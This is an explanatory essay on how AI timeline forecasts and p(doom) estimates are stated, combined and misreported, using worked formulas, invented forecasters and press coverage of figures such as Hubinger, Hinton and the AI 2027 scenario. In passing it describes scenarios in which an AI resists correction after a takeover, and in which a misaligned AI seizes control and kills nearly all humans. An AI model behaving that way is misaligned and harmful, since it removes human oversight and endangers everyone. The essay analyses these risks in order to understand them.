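# Reporting AI timelines and AI risk probabilities together: what single numbers leave out and what structured surveys recover

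## What a date, a risk probability and the two together tell a reader

Forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence mostly come in two forms. An AI timeline is a forecaster's probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a defined milestone. The usual milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, although each survey defines it differently. A risk probability, informally called p(doom), is the forecaster's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction or permanent loss of control. Researchers, company executives and members of forecasting sites publish both, but the press normally reports only one of the two, either a year or a percentage.

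A forecaster's risk estimate for a given period depends partly on when they expect advanced AI, because most of the catastrophes that worry forecasters cannot happen before the AI that would cause them exists. Someone who expects AGI in the 22nd century may consider it extremely dangerous and still give a very low risk for the next thirty years. A reader who saw only the low figure would take it for confidence in the technology.

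### Reading a timeline

F(t) is the probability that AGI has arrived by the end of year t. This cumulative distribution function never falls as t increases, and it rises towards 100%, or towards a lower limit if the forecaster thinks AGI may never arrive. For example, an invented forecaster at the end of 2026 gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2028, 21% by 2029, 30% by 2030, 50% by 2035, 80% by 2060 and 90% by 2100. The remaining 10% covers arrival after 2100 and no arrival at all.

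A quantile is the date by which a stated share of the probability has accumulated, so this forecaster's 10% quantile is 2028 and the 80% quantile is 2060. The median year is the 50% quantile, 2035. The modal year, which the forecaster thinks most likely, is the year in which F climbs most. Here it is 2029, with 11 percentage points, yet the forecaster thinks it 79% likely that AGI will not exist by the end of that year. Many timelines have this lopsided shape, with a steep early rise and a long tail, which puts the mode well before the median. The difference mattered for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* later set out the scenario writers' changing median years.

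The mean arrival date is of little use here because, as *What do you mean by a two-year AGI timeline?* explains, any nonzero probability on "never" makes it infinite or undefined. A speaker with a "two-year timeline" probably means the median, but may have no particular measure in mind. The same note recommends stating the chance of "never" next to the year whenever that chance is more than negligible. A forecaster whose cumulative probability of arrival, F, levels off at 40% has no median year to report.

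Single years from different sources are hard to compare. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper on AI risk and economic growth, lists 2027, 2032, 2033, 2040 and 2047 as expected arrival dates for transformative AI, roughly AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. *AI 2027* is one source for 2027, 2032 is a median from the forecasting site Metaculus, and 2047 comes from a survey of AI researchers. These years are different points on different probability distributions, and the sources define the technology in different ways.

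The best date to headline depends on how the reader will use it. Colbourn (2026), in *AI Risk Timelines: 10% Chance by Year X Should Be the Headline*, argues that people who want to prevent a catastrophe should work to the 10% date, because the stakes are too high to plan around the 50% date. For the invented forecaster, this moves the deadline from 2035 to 2028 with no change in belief. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, prefers to give two points. Reanalysing a large survey of AI researchers, Adamczewski reports that the median expert sees a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103. Reporting only the median year, 2073, would have left out the 55-year spread between those dates.

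Adamczewski's reanalysis also shows how much of a published curve can come from people other than the forecaster. Elicitation is the procedure that turns beliefs into stated numbers. In this survey, each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, and analysts then fitted a continuous curve to them. Earlier analyses used a type of curve (the gamma distribution) that can match two points exactly but in general not three. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. The respondents never saw the curves. Adamczewski found that the choice of curve hardly changes the aggregate results, so it matters mainly to readers who want to know what an individual thinks. The wording or form of a question can affect the results more, and a difference in answers that comes from wording or form rather than content is called a framing effect.

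### What a risk probability has to name

To use a risk probability such as "20%", a reader needs to know the event, the time horizon, any condition attached and the kind of view it expresses. *Stop talking about p(doom)* (Isaac King, 2024) lists some of the things people mean by "p(doom)": that AI kills everyone within five to ten years, that it does so within 80 to 200 years, that everyone dies shortly after AGI arrives, or that everyone dies shortly after superintelligence (AI far beyond the best human minds in practically every field) arrives. One person could hold very different probabilities for these four without inconsistency.

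*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of dangers from AI, notes that "doom" generally includes human extinction, the permanent disempowerment of humanity or the collapse of civilisation. But in *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a small poll on the Effective Altruism Forum, about 80% of 21 respondents did not count disempowerment as doom. Twenty-one volunteers on one forum cannot establish how the word is generally used, but their answers show that a reader can't safely assume which meaning someone intends. A commenter on King's essay imagines two people who both think that AI will very probably take control away from humanity, but don't particularly expect it to kill everyone. One counts disempowerment as doom and reports 90%, while the other counts only extinction and reports 5%. Their answers differ by 85 points although they picture nearly the same future, and they never reach their real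 disagreement, which is whether losing control is acceptable in exchange for AI. Some people also include other causes, such as nuclear war or climate change, in their p(doom).

The horizon is the date or period within which the event must happen to count. King mentions that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means "ever", while one of the essay's readers on the Effective Altruism Forum observed that most discussions seemed to concern the next ten years or less. The same reader described the view that current language models will not lead to AGI, but that real AGI will be hard to control. Someone who holds this view can, without contradiction, give a high risk before 2100 and a low one before 2030.

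Conditions cause more trouble because speakers often leave them out. A conditional probability is the probability of an event on the assumption that another event happens, for example catastrophe given that AGI is built. An unconditional probability makes no such assumption, so it includes the chance that AGI never arrives and the forecaster's guess about how people will respond to the danger. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about 10% for an AI catastrophe this century is unconditional and already allows for a serious effort to reduce the risk. McAleese's own guess of 50% is compatible with Ord's estimate because it assumes that superintelligence is created in 2022, with little safety research done.

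Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, argued in a thread against trading p(doom) figures and asked instead for "action-conditional doom", the risk if people take a particular action. This is more useful for choosing a policy, though it also needs care. Readers discussing the thread on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place, considered the probability of doom if someone builds superintelligence soon, "using present techniques". One objected that developers will have other techniques by then, so the answer could greatly overstate the actual risk, and that listeners would keep mistaking it for a prediction about the current course.

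A risk probability can also be either an inside view or an all-things-considered view. An inside view is what a forecaster's own model or arguments imply, before any adjustment for other people's opinions or for error in the model. The all-things-considered view is the final probability after those adjustments. A blog post called *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (2026) gives both. Its inside view is 42.22%. The author then gives 60% of the weight to the median forecast of superforecasters, people with high measured accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. That median was 0.88% for a related catastrophe by 2050, and the weighted result is 17.42%. A year earlier, the same author had an inside view of 37.5% and a final probability of 3.38%. The inside view rose by less than five percentage points while the final probability rose fivefold, mostly because the author had changed the adjustment.

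Dates need the same label. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* offers sample wordings, including one in which the speaker says they have simply adopted another researcher's timeline. If ten people repeat one researcher's median year without saying so, their audience will mistake one forecast for ten.

### How the date and the risk fit together

Let f(t) be the probability that AGI arrives in year t, which is F(t) − F(t − 1). Let c(t, T) be the probability of a catastrophe by year T, given that AGI arrived in year t. The risk by year T is then

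R(T) = Σ f(t) × c(t, T), summed over all arrival years t up to T.

Each possible arrival year contributes its own probability multiplied by the danger that follows from it. Suppose the danger is the same whenever AGI arrives, and that a catastrophe, if there is one, comes quickly. Then c(t, T) is a constant c, the f(t) add up to F(T), and the formula shrinks to

R(T) = F(T) × c.

Whether "quickly" is reasonable depends on the threat. McAleese treats superintelligence as a "step risk", where the danger spikes during or just after its arrival, rather than a "state risk" such as an asteroid strike, where the danger builds up for as long as humanity stays exposed. The short formula works well for a step risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* allows for a slower route, in which an AI takes over with goals that suit humanity at first, circumstances change, and the AI resists correction. If such a failure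 took twenty years, only arrivals by 2080 could contribute to the risk by 2100, so F(2100) × c would be too high.

Now take two forecasters who both report a 20% risk of catastrophe by 2100.

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2040, F(2040) | 70% | 5% |
| AGI by 2100, F(2100) | 95% | 25% |
| Catastrophe given AGI, c | 21% | 80% |
| Risk by 2040 | about 15% | 4% |
| Risk by 2100 | 20% | 20% |

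A thinks AGI is nearly certain this century and will probably turn out all right. B doubts that anyone will build it before 2100 but expects disaster if someone does. A reader couldn't tell them apart from the 20% alone, yet A puts the risk before 2040 almost four times as high as B does. Evidence that would reassure one of them might also leave the other unmoved. Proof that current methods cannot lead to AGI would greatly lower A's near-term figure but barely change B's, while a breakthrough in AI safety would change B's view of what happens after AGI arrives more than A's.

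A's and B's risk estimates also stay close for as long as AGI has not arrived. If 2040 passes without AGI and neither has learned anything else, A's estimate of the risk by 2100 becomes 17.5% and B's becomes 16.8%. If AGI arrives, A's estimate changes only slightly, to 21%, while B's rises to 80%.

The same thing happens with the illustrative values in *The Economics of p(doom)*. Its authors split the risk into four probabilities: that transformative AI arrives within the period, that it takes over, that its goals are misaligned with human flourishing, and that an AI with good goals at the outset later proves impossible to correct. With p₁ to p₄ for these in order,

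p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

The first term covers AI that is misaligned from the start, and the second covers AI that goes wrong later. Here p₁ corresponds to F(T), and the rest of the formula is c. Setting all four probabilities to 50%, a position the paper calls radical agnosticism, gives a p(doom) of 19%, with c at 37.5%. If arrival is certain, takeover has a 30% chance, misalignment 30% and failure of correction 50%, p(doom) is almost the same, at 20%, but c is 19.5%. The paper adds that cases with equal p(doom) can differ widely in economic growth and human welfare, because the benefits of AI also depend on the components.

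One reader in the LessWrong discussion of Yudkowsky's thread argued that bare numbers can leave people worse informed than no numbers at all. Two people who tell each other that their averages are both seven will assume that they agree, although the figures behind the averages may be completely different. Before the exchange, they at least knew that they knew nothing about each other's figures. Another reader replied that people should be taught how numbers mislead, and that scenarios should be published next to the numbers. The example of A and B supports the reply more than the complaint, because two further numbers, F(2100) and F(2040), are enough to show their disagreement.

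### What a pair leaves open

A paired disclosure gives both a timeline and a risk probability from the same forecaster. It tends to include only a median year and a total risk. Those would have been enough to distinguish A, whose median falls before 2040, from B, who has no median this century, but they are usually not enough to recover c.

Suppose someone reports a median of 2050 and a 20% risk by 2100. The median fixes F(2050) at 50%, but F(2100) could be anywhere from 50% to 100%. Dividing 20% by those limits puts c between 20% and 40%. A forecaster who gives AGI a 95% chance by 2100 must have a c of 21%, while one who gives it a 55% chance must have a c of 36%. If c is constant, publishing F for the same year as the risk removes the ambiguity.

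Forecasters who give the same median date and the same total risk may still disagree about how the risk depends on when AGI arrives. For example, forecasters C and D might both give AGI a 40% chance of arriving in the 2030s, a 40% chance of arriving in the 2060s, and a 20% chance of arriving after 2100 or never. C puts the risk at 25% whenever AGI arrives. D puts it at 40% for an arrival in the 2030s and 10% for one in the 2060s, when people will have had longer to prepare. Both have a median date in the 2060s and a total risk of 20% by 2100. Through the end of the 2030s, however, C's risk is 10% and D's is 16%. If AGI didn't arrive until the 2060s, C would still put the risk at 25%, while D would put it at 10%.

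D's numbers do not quite measure the value of a delay. The 10% describes worlds in which AGI happens to come late, perhaps because it was hard to build or because governments were careful. Forcing a delay on a world where AGI was easy to build would not necessarily make that world as safe.

McAleese made a rough estimate of how delay changes the risk. Starting from the 50% guess for a superintelligence arriving in 2022, McAleese assumed that each extra year of research on alignment (making an AI's goals fit human ones) would lower the risk by about one percentage point, so the problem would take around fifty years to solve. The risk would then be 40% for a superintelligence arriving in 2032 and 20% for one arriving in 2052. McAleese calls the estimates very uncertain, and the steady decline is also a guess. Diminishing returns would make the risk fall quickly at first and then slowly, while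 growth in the number of researchers would have the opposite effect. A later arrival could even be more dangerous if there were a war, or if a stock of idle computing hardware let a new system scale up suddenly.

Delaying superintelligence also leaves humanity exposed for longer to threats outside AI that a well-aligned system might protect against. Natural disasters add only about 0.0001 percentage points of risk a year, according to McAleese, who uses Ord's figures. Engineered pathogens and other new technologies might add much more. McAleese estimates that delay lowers total risk only while these other threats together add less than about one percentage point for each year without superintelligence. A median year and a p(doom) leave all of this out, and a forecaster who wants to inform a debate about slowing AI down has to give c separately for early and late arrival.

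The date and the risk must also refer to the same level of AI. In a 2014 expert survey that McAleese cites, the median respondent gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040, but only a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow within two years and a 75% chance within thirty. Someone who multiplies the probability of human-level AI by the risk from superintelligence will therefore overestimate the near-term risk.

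The formula leaves out AI catastrophes that don't require AGI. For example, a specialised system that helps someone design a pathogen could be enough to cause one. *The Economics of p(doom)* makes the same simplification, assuming that AI poses no existential risk if transformative AI never arrives, which keeps the algebra short. A fuller version of R(T) adds a separate term for catastrophes that happen without AGI. Even a small term can change what a reader infers. If 2 of the 20 percentage points that A and B each report belong in that term, A's implied danger from AGI drops from 21% to 19%, and B's from 80% to 72%. The correction is about four times as large for B because B's risk is divided by a smaller probability of AGI, 25%. Readers therefore most need to know whether a reported risk includes catastrophes from lesser systems when the person reporting it is sceptical about AGI.

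## The single p(doom) figure in public debate

The term p(doom) probably dates from a 2009 comment on LessWrong and spread beyond that forum in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4. In September 2026 it reached a mass audience. Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Coxon's post drew over 110 million views on X, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, agreed in a reply that AI could kill everyone and wrote, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (quoted in Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*).

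### What five speakers specified

Hubinger specified the event, the death of all humans, and the time frame, ten years. He stated no conditions, so the figure, read plainly, already accounts for any safety work done in that time. The word "personally" shows that it is his own opinion, but readers can't tell whether he had adjusted it for his colleagues' views.

Other well-known speakers have specified less. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, gave a 10% to 20% chance that AI systems "will take over", in a CBS interview covered in Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, gave only a comparison when he called doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" in Axios'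 *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board during the September episode, also gave no number, but wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently.

| Speaker and occasion | Figure | Event | Horizon | Condition | Kind of view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
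| Hubinger, post on X, September 2026 | over 10% | AI kills all humans | next decade | none | personal; any adjustment for others' views unclear |
| Hinton, CBS interview, April 2025 | 10–20% | AI takes over | none | none | "wild guess" |
| Amodei, to Axios, 2025 | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none | none | not stated |
| LeCun, quoted by Axios, 2026 | less likely than nuclear holocaust | "doom", undefined | none | none | considers any figure a wild guess |
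| Christiano, written statement, September 2026 | "I expect" | permanent loss of control | none | superintelligence built without more robust alignment | personal; any adjustment unclear |

Christiano's sentence is the only one of the five with an explicit condition, and it gives some information about c, the danger once the technology exists. "I expect" suggests a probability above 50% under that condition, but the sentence doesn't give the overall risk. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports another remark, in which Christiano saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". That remark gives a rough time frame but no number for the risk.

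Hinton's figure has stayed around 10% to 20%, but the event and time horizon attached to it have changed. According to a session summary, Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), he gave a 20% chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years. Fortune (2026) described his view as a 10% to 20% chance of human extinction within 30 years. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026), he told the BBC programme *Newsnight* in September 2026 that 10% seemed a not unreasonable estimate for a claim like Hubinger's, that 1% would be silly, and that nobody knows how to work it out. He also said that he used to place the danger 30 to 50 years away, later 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or less.

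Hinton's reported statements are consistent with his 10% to 20% covering either a fixed period, such as thirty years, or all future time. If the figure had always covered a fixed period, expecting the danger that much sooner should have raised it, unless he had also come to think AI less dangerous. If it covers all future time, an earlier date need not change it.

### How headlines and lists combine the figures

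Hubinger's statement was the most complete of those with a number, but reporters changed it within a day or two. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) dropped the "more than" and said the risk applies "without proper safeguards". Hubinger had given 10% as a lower bound, so his estimate could have been 15% or 60%, and he had not made it depend on missing safeguards. GDN Online kept "greater than" and included his remark that the risk from existing models was low.

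*10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (Chen, 2026) combined Hubinger's probability with Coxon's date. Coxon had written that the people building AI believe it "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade, but he gave no probability. Chen credits the number to Hubinger in the summary beneath the headline, but anyone who read only the headline saw a forecast that neither man had made. If Hubinger's 10% were spread evenly over his ten years, only about 4% would fall before the end of 2030.

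Axios published two articles on the same day that reported the same people's estimates differently. In one, Elon Musk had put the risk "as high as 20%" and Amodei had said 25%; in the other, Musk was "around 20%" and Amodei 10% to 25%. The first article also presented Hubinger's post as a position that Hinton, Musk and Amodei had echoed for years, although "really, really badly" could cover many futures in which people survive. The second warned readers that people mean different events by "doom", but it didn't specify which event each percentage referred to.

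PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems, ranks individuals' p(doom) estimates in a single list with survey averages and familiar dangers, such as one trigger pull in Russian roulette, weekly BASE jumping for a year, and the yearly risk of a shark attack. The dangers help readers judge the size of a percentage, but they cover different periods, from an instant for the trigger pull to a year for the shark attack. For many of the individuals' estimates, the period is unknown. An earlier version, PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values*, acknowledged that definitions differed and that the time horizon was often missing.

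A person's rank in such a list can depend on which of their estimates the compiler picks. In its earlier list, PauseAI ranked Hinton below Amodei and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, and noted that Hinton's figure was for extinction within 30 years if AI goes unregulated. Pause IA's French ranking, *Classement p(doom) des scientifiques*, puts him above both because it uses an estimate of about 50%.

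### Yudkowsky's objections

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom the public might expect to defend p(doom), is one of its strongest critics. He wrote on X that he had spent two decades telling people to stop trading made-up AI timelines at parties, only for them to start trading p(doom) instead. The LessWrong post that reproduces the thread, *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, very probably dates from 2025, because it was online by mid-December of that year and a commenter treats 2025 as the present. In 2008 he had already written that "Numbers should come from numbers" and advised against producing numerical probabilities by non-numerical means.

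He gave five objections. Two of them were that the risk should be conditional on what people do and that equal numbers can hide very different models. Both concern the missing information that separated forecasters A and B in the previous section, and stating the condition and the components would largely answer them.

His third objection is harder to address. He regards these figures as rough log-odds and thinks that forcing intuitions into that form may damage a person's thinking. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. Suppose someone's best guess is 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4, but they trust those odds only to within a factor of three either way. They could as easily have said 8%, which would place them among the optimists on a ranked list, or 43%, which would place them among the pessimists.

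Fourth, most people lack basic training in calibration. When a well-calibrated person gives many events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them occur. Training on everyday questions would help people use the scale consistently, but it couldn't show whether they can judge unprecedented events well. *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (Gold, 2026) makes a related complaint about Hubinger's post, which is that journalists and the public hear "10%" from an alignment lead and assume it is an expert estimate, though no field has a record of predicting AI-caused extinction. The lack of a record is also a reason to doubt anyone who confidently puts the risk near zero.

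The last objection, from Yudkowsky, is social. He thinks people treat p(doom) as "some sort of weird astrological sign", which makes it harder to think about the underlying questions without pressure. He thinks the use of timelines as a marker of personal identity is even worse.

### The replies

One participant in the LessWrong discussion called the probability of AI takeover "a totally reasonable question" and thought it would be crazy to discuss takeover risk without giving a bottom-line estimate. "AI takeover" also refers to a specific event, unlike "doom". The same participant argued that timelines matter more because they bear more directly on decisions. Someone choosing between a ten-year research programme and a one-year project needs to know how much time is likely left. The total takeover risk depends on facts that matter to the choice, such as how likely misalignment is and which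 precautions developers take, but the total alone doesn't favour either project.

Another reply was that numbers let people check whether their beliefs are consistent. For example, a person might estimate a 20% chance of AGI by 2040 and a 30% chance of an AI takeover by the same year. If takeover requires AGI, at least one of these estimates must be wrong. If the person had called the first "unlikely" and the second "possible", the inconsistency would have been easy to miss. The LessWrong post also recommends numbers over words like "probably", which people understand differently, but suggests a range when a single percentage would be more exact than the belief behind it.

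A critic answered that a number summarizes someone's thinking but gives readers little idea of how they reached it. This critic keeps numbers out of their own posts because, in their experience, about half the comments would otherwise be about the number. The two sides partly want different things. A forecaster can use rough numbers in private to find contradictions and still have good reason to expect a bad conversation if one appears in a headline.

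Yudkowsky suggested asking people for the minimum necessary and sufficient policy that would prevent extinction, instead of asking for their p(doom). This gets people talking about causes and remedies, but commenters quickly found gaps in the question. One asked whether the policy would be a national regulator's, a treaty's, or an idea placed directly in the minds of the top 20 people at the top 20 labs. Another asked whether "prevent" meant reducing the chance of extinction to 50%, 10%, 1% or zero. A third remembered Yudkowsky saying that he would accept any solution with a risk of 50% or less, but couldn't find the source. Two people who propose different policies may just have different thresholds in mind, so the question needs to state a risk level to make their answers comparable.

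### What people withhold or adjust

Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, refused to give an interviewer his p(doom). *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* quotes him as saying that he was not very confident in his answer and that routinely asking for quick estimates makes them look more important than they are. Such a refusal keeps one rough figure off lists of p(doom) estimates, but it may also bias those lists if the people most aware of their uncertainty are the most likely to decline.

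In 2024 Hinton said that he thought the existential risk was above 50%, but that he didn't usually say so because other people think it is lower. Taking everyone's opinions into account, he arrived at 10% to 20%. The first figure is an inside view and the second an all-things-considered view, and a reader who sees only one of them may be off by a factor of three or more. A table on the site Sizzltek, copied from Wikipedia, gives both with labels, whereas If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, part of a book's publicity campaign, quotes only the higher one. Other experts' disagreement is evidence, and a careful forecaster may lower a number because of it, so Hinton's adjustment isn't necessarily a concession to social pressure.

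A LessWrong user faced the same choice in *Are we misreporting p(doom)s?*. Every future they could imagine with continued AI development ended badly, but they reported 50% to allow for things they hadn't considered. They worried that listeners would think half of the foreseeable scenarios turn out well. One reply suggested the term Knightian uncertainty, meaning uncertainty that a person can't put a probability on. The term describes the user's doubt but doesn't settle which number to report. The user could report both, as "100% in the scenarios I can construct, 50% after allowing for what I may have missed."

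Some people also change their answer for the audience. One commenter on Yudkowsky's thread tells an average person only that the risk is above 1%, and adds that no airline would fly a plane with that chance of crashing. In the resignation thread, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon more broadly accused many executives and senior researchers of choosing their words "to sound sensible" in the press while expressing fear privately. This is one former employee's account of conversations that outsiders can't check, and it doesn't show how far anyone's stated probability differs from the one they believe.

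The evidence that people sort each other into camps by p(doom) is weaker still. A LessWrong commenter complained that people with a low number often recommend ignoring anyone whose number is too high, and vice versa. If this is common, people have a reason to state a figure closer to the one their group expects, and those who won't may leave the conversation. Another participant thought the number spreads more because of anxiety than group loyalty. Both are plausible guesses based on personal observation. Asking the same researchers for their figure once anonymously and once by name would show how much they adjust it in public.

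Public criticism could push numbers down too. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, responded to Hinton's forecasts with "Enough predictions" and called doom predictions "hurtful". He also said that Hinton's 10% to 20% was "not grounded on science". Hinton replied, in *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026), that he was only pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. He had already told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess". So the two men agree that the figure wasn't derived scientifically, but disagree about whether a guess that large is reason enough for alarm. Such a guess can justify caution, but it can't support ranking an estimate of 15% below one of 20%.

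### Replacing the number with two coordinates

A contributor to LessWrong proposed that speakers drop the probability and instead say whether they expect dangerous AGI after a long or a short time, and whether they expect alignment to be easy or hard. A plus stands for a long time or an easy problem, and a minus for a short time or a hard one. Time comes first, so "doom−+" means that AGI is coming soon but alignment is easy. The contributor argued that this notation conveys more than a p(doom) of 97%, which leaves out the speaker's reasons, and that people were using p(doom) mainly to tell "doomers" from accelerationists, who want AI developed faster.

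The scheme separates forecasters A and B, who both put the risk by 2100 at 20%. Here "short" means a probability above 50% that AGI arrives by 2040, and "hard" means that c, the chance of catastrophe given AGI, is above 50%. A gives a 70% probability of AGI by 2040 and a c of 21%, which makes A doom−+ (not hard, short). B gives 5% and 80%, which makes B doom+− (hard, not short).

But the proposal doesn't supply any such cut-offs, so one person's "short" may be five years and another's thirty. Even with agreed cut-offs, the signs leave out most of the information about size. Under the simple formula from the previous section, the risk by 2040 is the product of the two probabilities, so someone at doom−− could put it anywhere from just over 25% to 100%. Both mixed positions allow anything from zero to 50%.

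The proposal also treats time and difficulty as separate, but many people think alignment is hard mainly because there is so little time. Forecaster D, who gave a 40% risk for an early arrival and 10% for a late one, gets the same two signs as C, who gave 25% for both. The signs don't show that D expects a later arrival to greatly reduce the risk, while C expects it to make no difference.

A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested splitting p(doom) into the chance of AGI and the chance of doom given AGI. Reporting both would take little extra space. Another reader doubted that this would make the figures better grounded, since doom is a one-off event with no base rate, and people who warn of it don't expect to be alive to collect on a bet if they are right. That doubt applies fully to the second probability but less to the first, because forecasters can be scored on whether AGI arrives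 by a given year, provided that they define AGI beforehand.

The two-sign proposal was a response to someone who had used numbers carefully. That person gave a 7% chance that any human would be alive in 100 years, rising to 98% if all AI research stopped or if the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, gained control of it. The proposer conceded that this was "not misleading at all". The estimate includes an event, a horizon and an alternative course of action, and the difference of 91 percentage points shows how much of the danger the speaker attributes to AI research as currently conducted. But readers still can't tell whether the speaker expects the dangerous systems in five years or in sixty.

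## AI 2027: how a most likely year was reported as a prediction

Reporters alter dates as well as risk probabilities. A well-documented case is *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was the lead author, and Eli Lifland did much of the forecasting. In the story, AI systems automate coding early in 2027 and then speed up AI research so much that superintelligence exists by December. In one ending, the leading company keeps racing a Chinese rival, and a misaligned AI kills nearly all humans in 2030. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and its AI turns out to be aligned.

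### What the year 2027 stood for

Lifland explained the choice of year in the AXRP podcast interview *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). When the team began writing in early 2024, 2027 was Kokotajlo's median for AGI, which the team defines as an AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. By publication, his median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. The team kept 2027 because moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work, and everyone still thought 2027 was close to the modal, or most likely, year.

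Two people whose medians are three years apart can have the same most likely year. The table shows two invented forecasts as of April 2025. The medians match Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, but the columns are not their actual distributions.

| AGI arrives in | Shorter tail: chance | Shorter tail: running total | Longer tail: chance | Longer tail: running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4% | 4% | 2% | 2% |
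| 2026 | 10% | 14% | 7% | 9% |
| 2027 | 19% | 33% | 12% | 21% |
| 2028 | 17% | 50% | 11% | 32% |
| 2029 | 11% | 61% | 8% | 40% |
| 2030 | 8% | 69% | 6% | 46% |
| 2031 | 5% | 74% | 5% | 51% |
| 2032–2035 | 10% | 84% | 14% | 65% |
| 2036–2050 | 9% | 93% | 20% | 85% |
| after 2050 or never | 7% | 100% | 15% | 100% |

Both forecasters consider 2027 the most likely single year. The first forecaster's median is the end of 2028 and the second's is in 2031, because the second puts less probability on the near years and more on the distant ones.

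The authors expect a long tail because AI companies are increasing their computing power and research staff at a pace that Lifland thinks they cannot keep up into the 2030s. AGI will arrive within a few years if it needs only a little more of both, but if it needs much more, growth will have slowed by then and each further step will take longer. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project described the uncertainty as "smeared out over more years in the right tail".

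Little of this was obvious from how the authors presented the scenario. In the summary on their website, which Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, they called it "our best guess", which could mean a mode, a median or a mean. The title named a single year, although they stressed their uncertainty in several parts of the scenario.

### The reports of January 2026

On the last day of 2025, the group released a new forecasting model with an interactive website. Within weeks, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his predicted date for the end of the world. The Guardian's article, which the Irish Examiner also ran as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, put autonomous coding in the early 2030s "as opposed to 2027" and superintelligence in 2034. The reporter did mention that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some authors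 had longer timelines.

In a correction later that month, the AI Futures Project said that the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had made the same two mistakes. They had compared the old modal year with the new model's output, which is a different kind of figure. They had also presented the website's default forecast as Kokotajlo's, although it used Lifland's parameters. A note on the site identified the parameters as Lifland's, but Lifland told AXRP that journalists credited the forecast to Kokotajlo anyway, probably because Kokotajlo is better known. Lifland has long expected AGI several years later than Kokotajlo does, so part of the apparent change in Kokotajlo's forecast was really the difference between their views.

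The business magazine Inc. made a larger mistake. *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) opened with the claim that Kokotajlo had predicted the world would end in April 2027, and added that he now forecast superintelligence for 2034. In the scenario, superintelligence doesn't exist until December 2027, and humanity survives until 2030 even in the bad ending.

The next table compares two of the reported shifts with the change in each author's median. A year given without a month counts as the middle of that year, as in the authors' records.

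| Comparison | 2025 figure | January 2026 figure | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous coding, as the Guardian reported it | 2027 (mode) | early 2030s (model output) | three years or more |
| Superintelligence, as Inc. reported it | April 2027 | 2034 | about seven years |
| AGI, Kokotajlo's median | 2028 | December 2030 | about two and a half years |
| AGI, Lifland's median | 2031 | January 2035 | about three and a half years |

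The modal year moved even less. Lifland put it at around 2028 or 2029 for both men after the change. The newspapers were right that the authors' timelines had lengthened, but the Guardian also quoted Kokotajlo as saying, "Our timelines were longer than 2027 when we published", so the delay should not be measured from 2027.

The headlines also changed which event was being forecast. The new forecast revised the dates for automated coding, AGI and superintelligence, but the Guardian's headline was about the destruction of humanity, even though its article noted that the forecast gave no date for that. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) likewise described Kokotajlo as rethinking "the Timeline for Humanity's End". Deriving an extinction date from an AGI date requires several more estimates, including the chance that the AI is misaligned, the chance that it then kills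 people, and how long it waits before doing so. Lifland puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans below 50%, and says many of his co-authors were close to 50% when they wrote the scenario.

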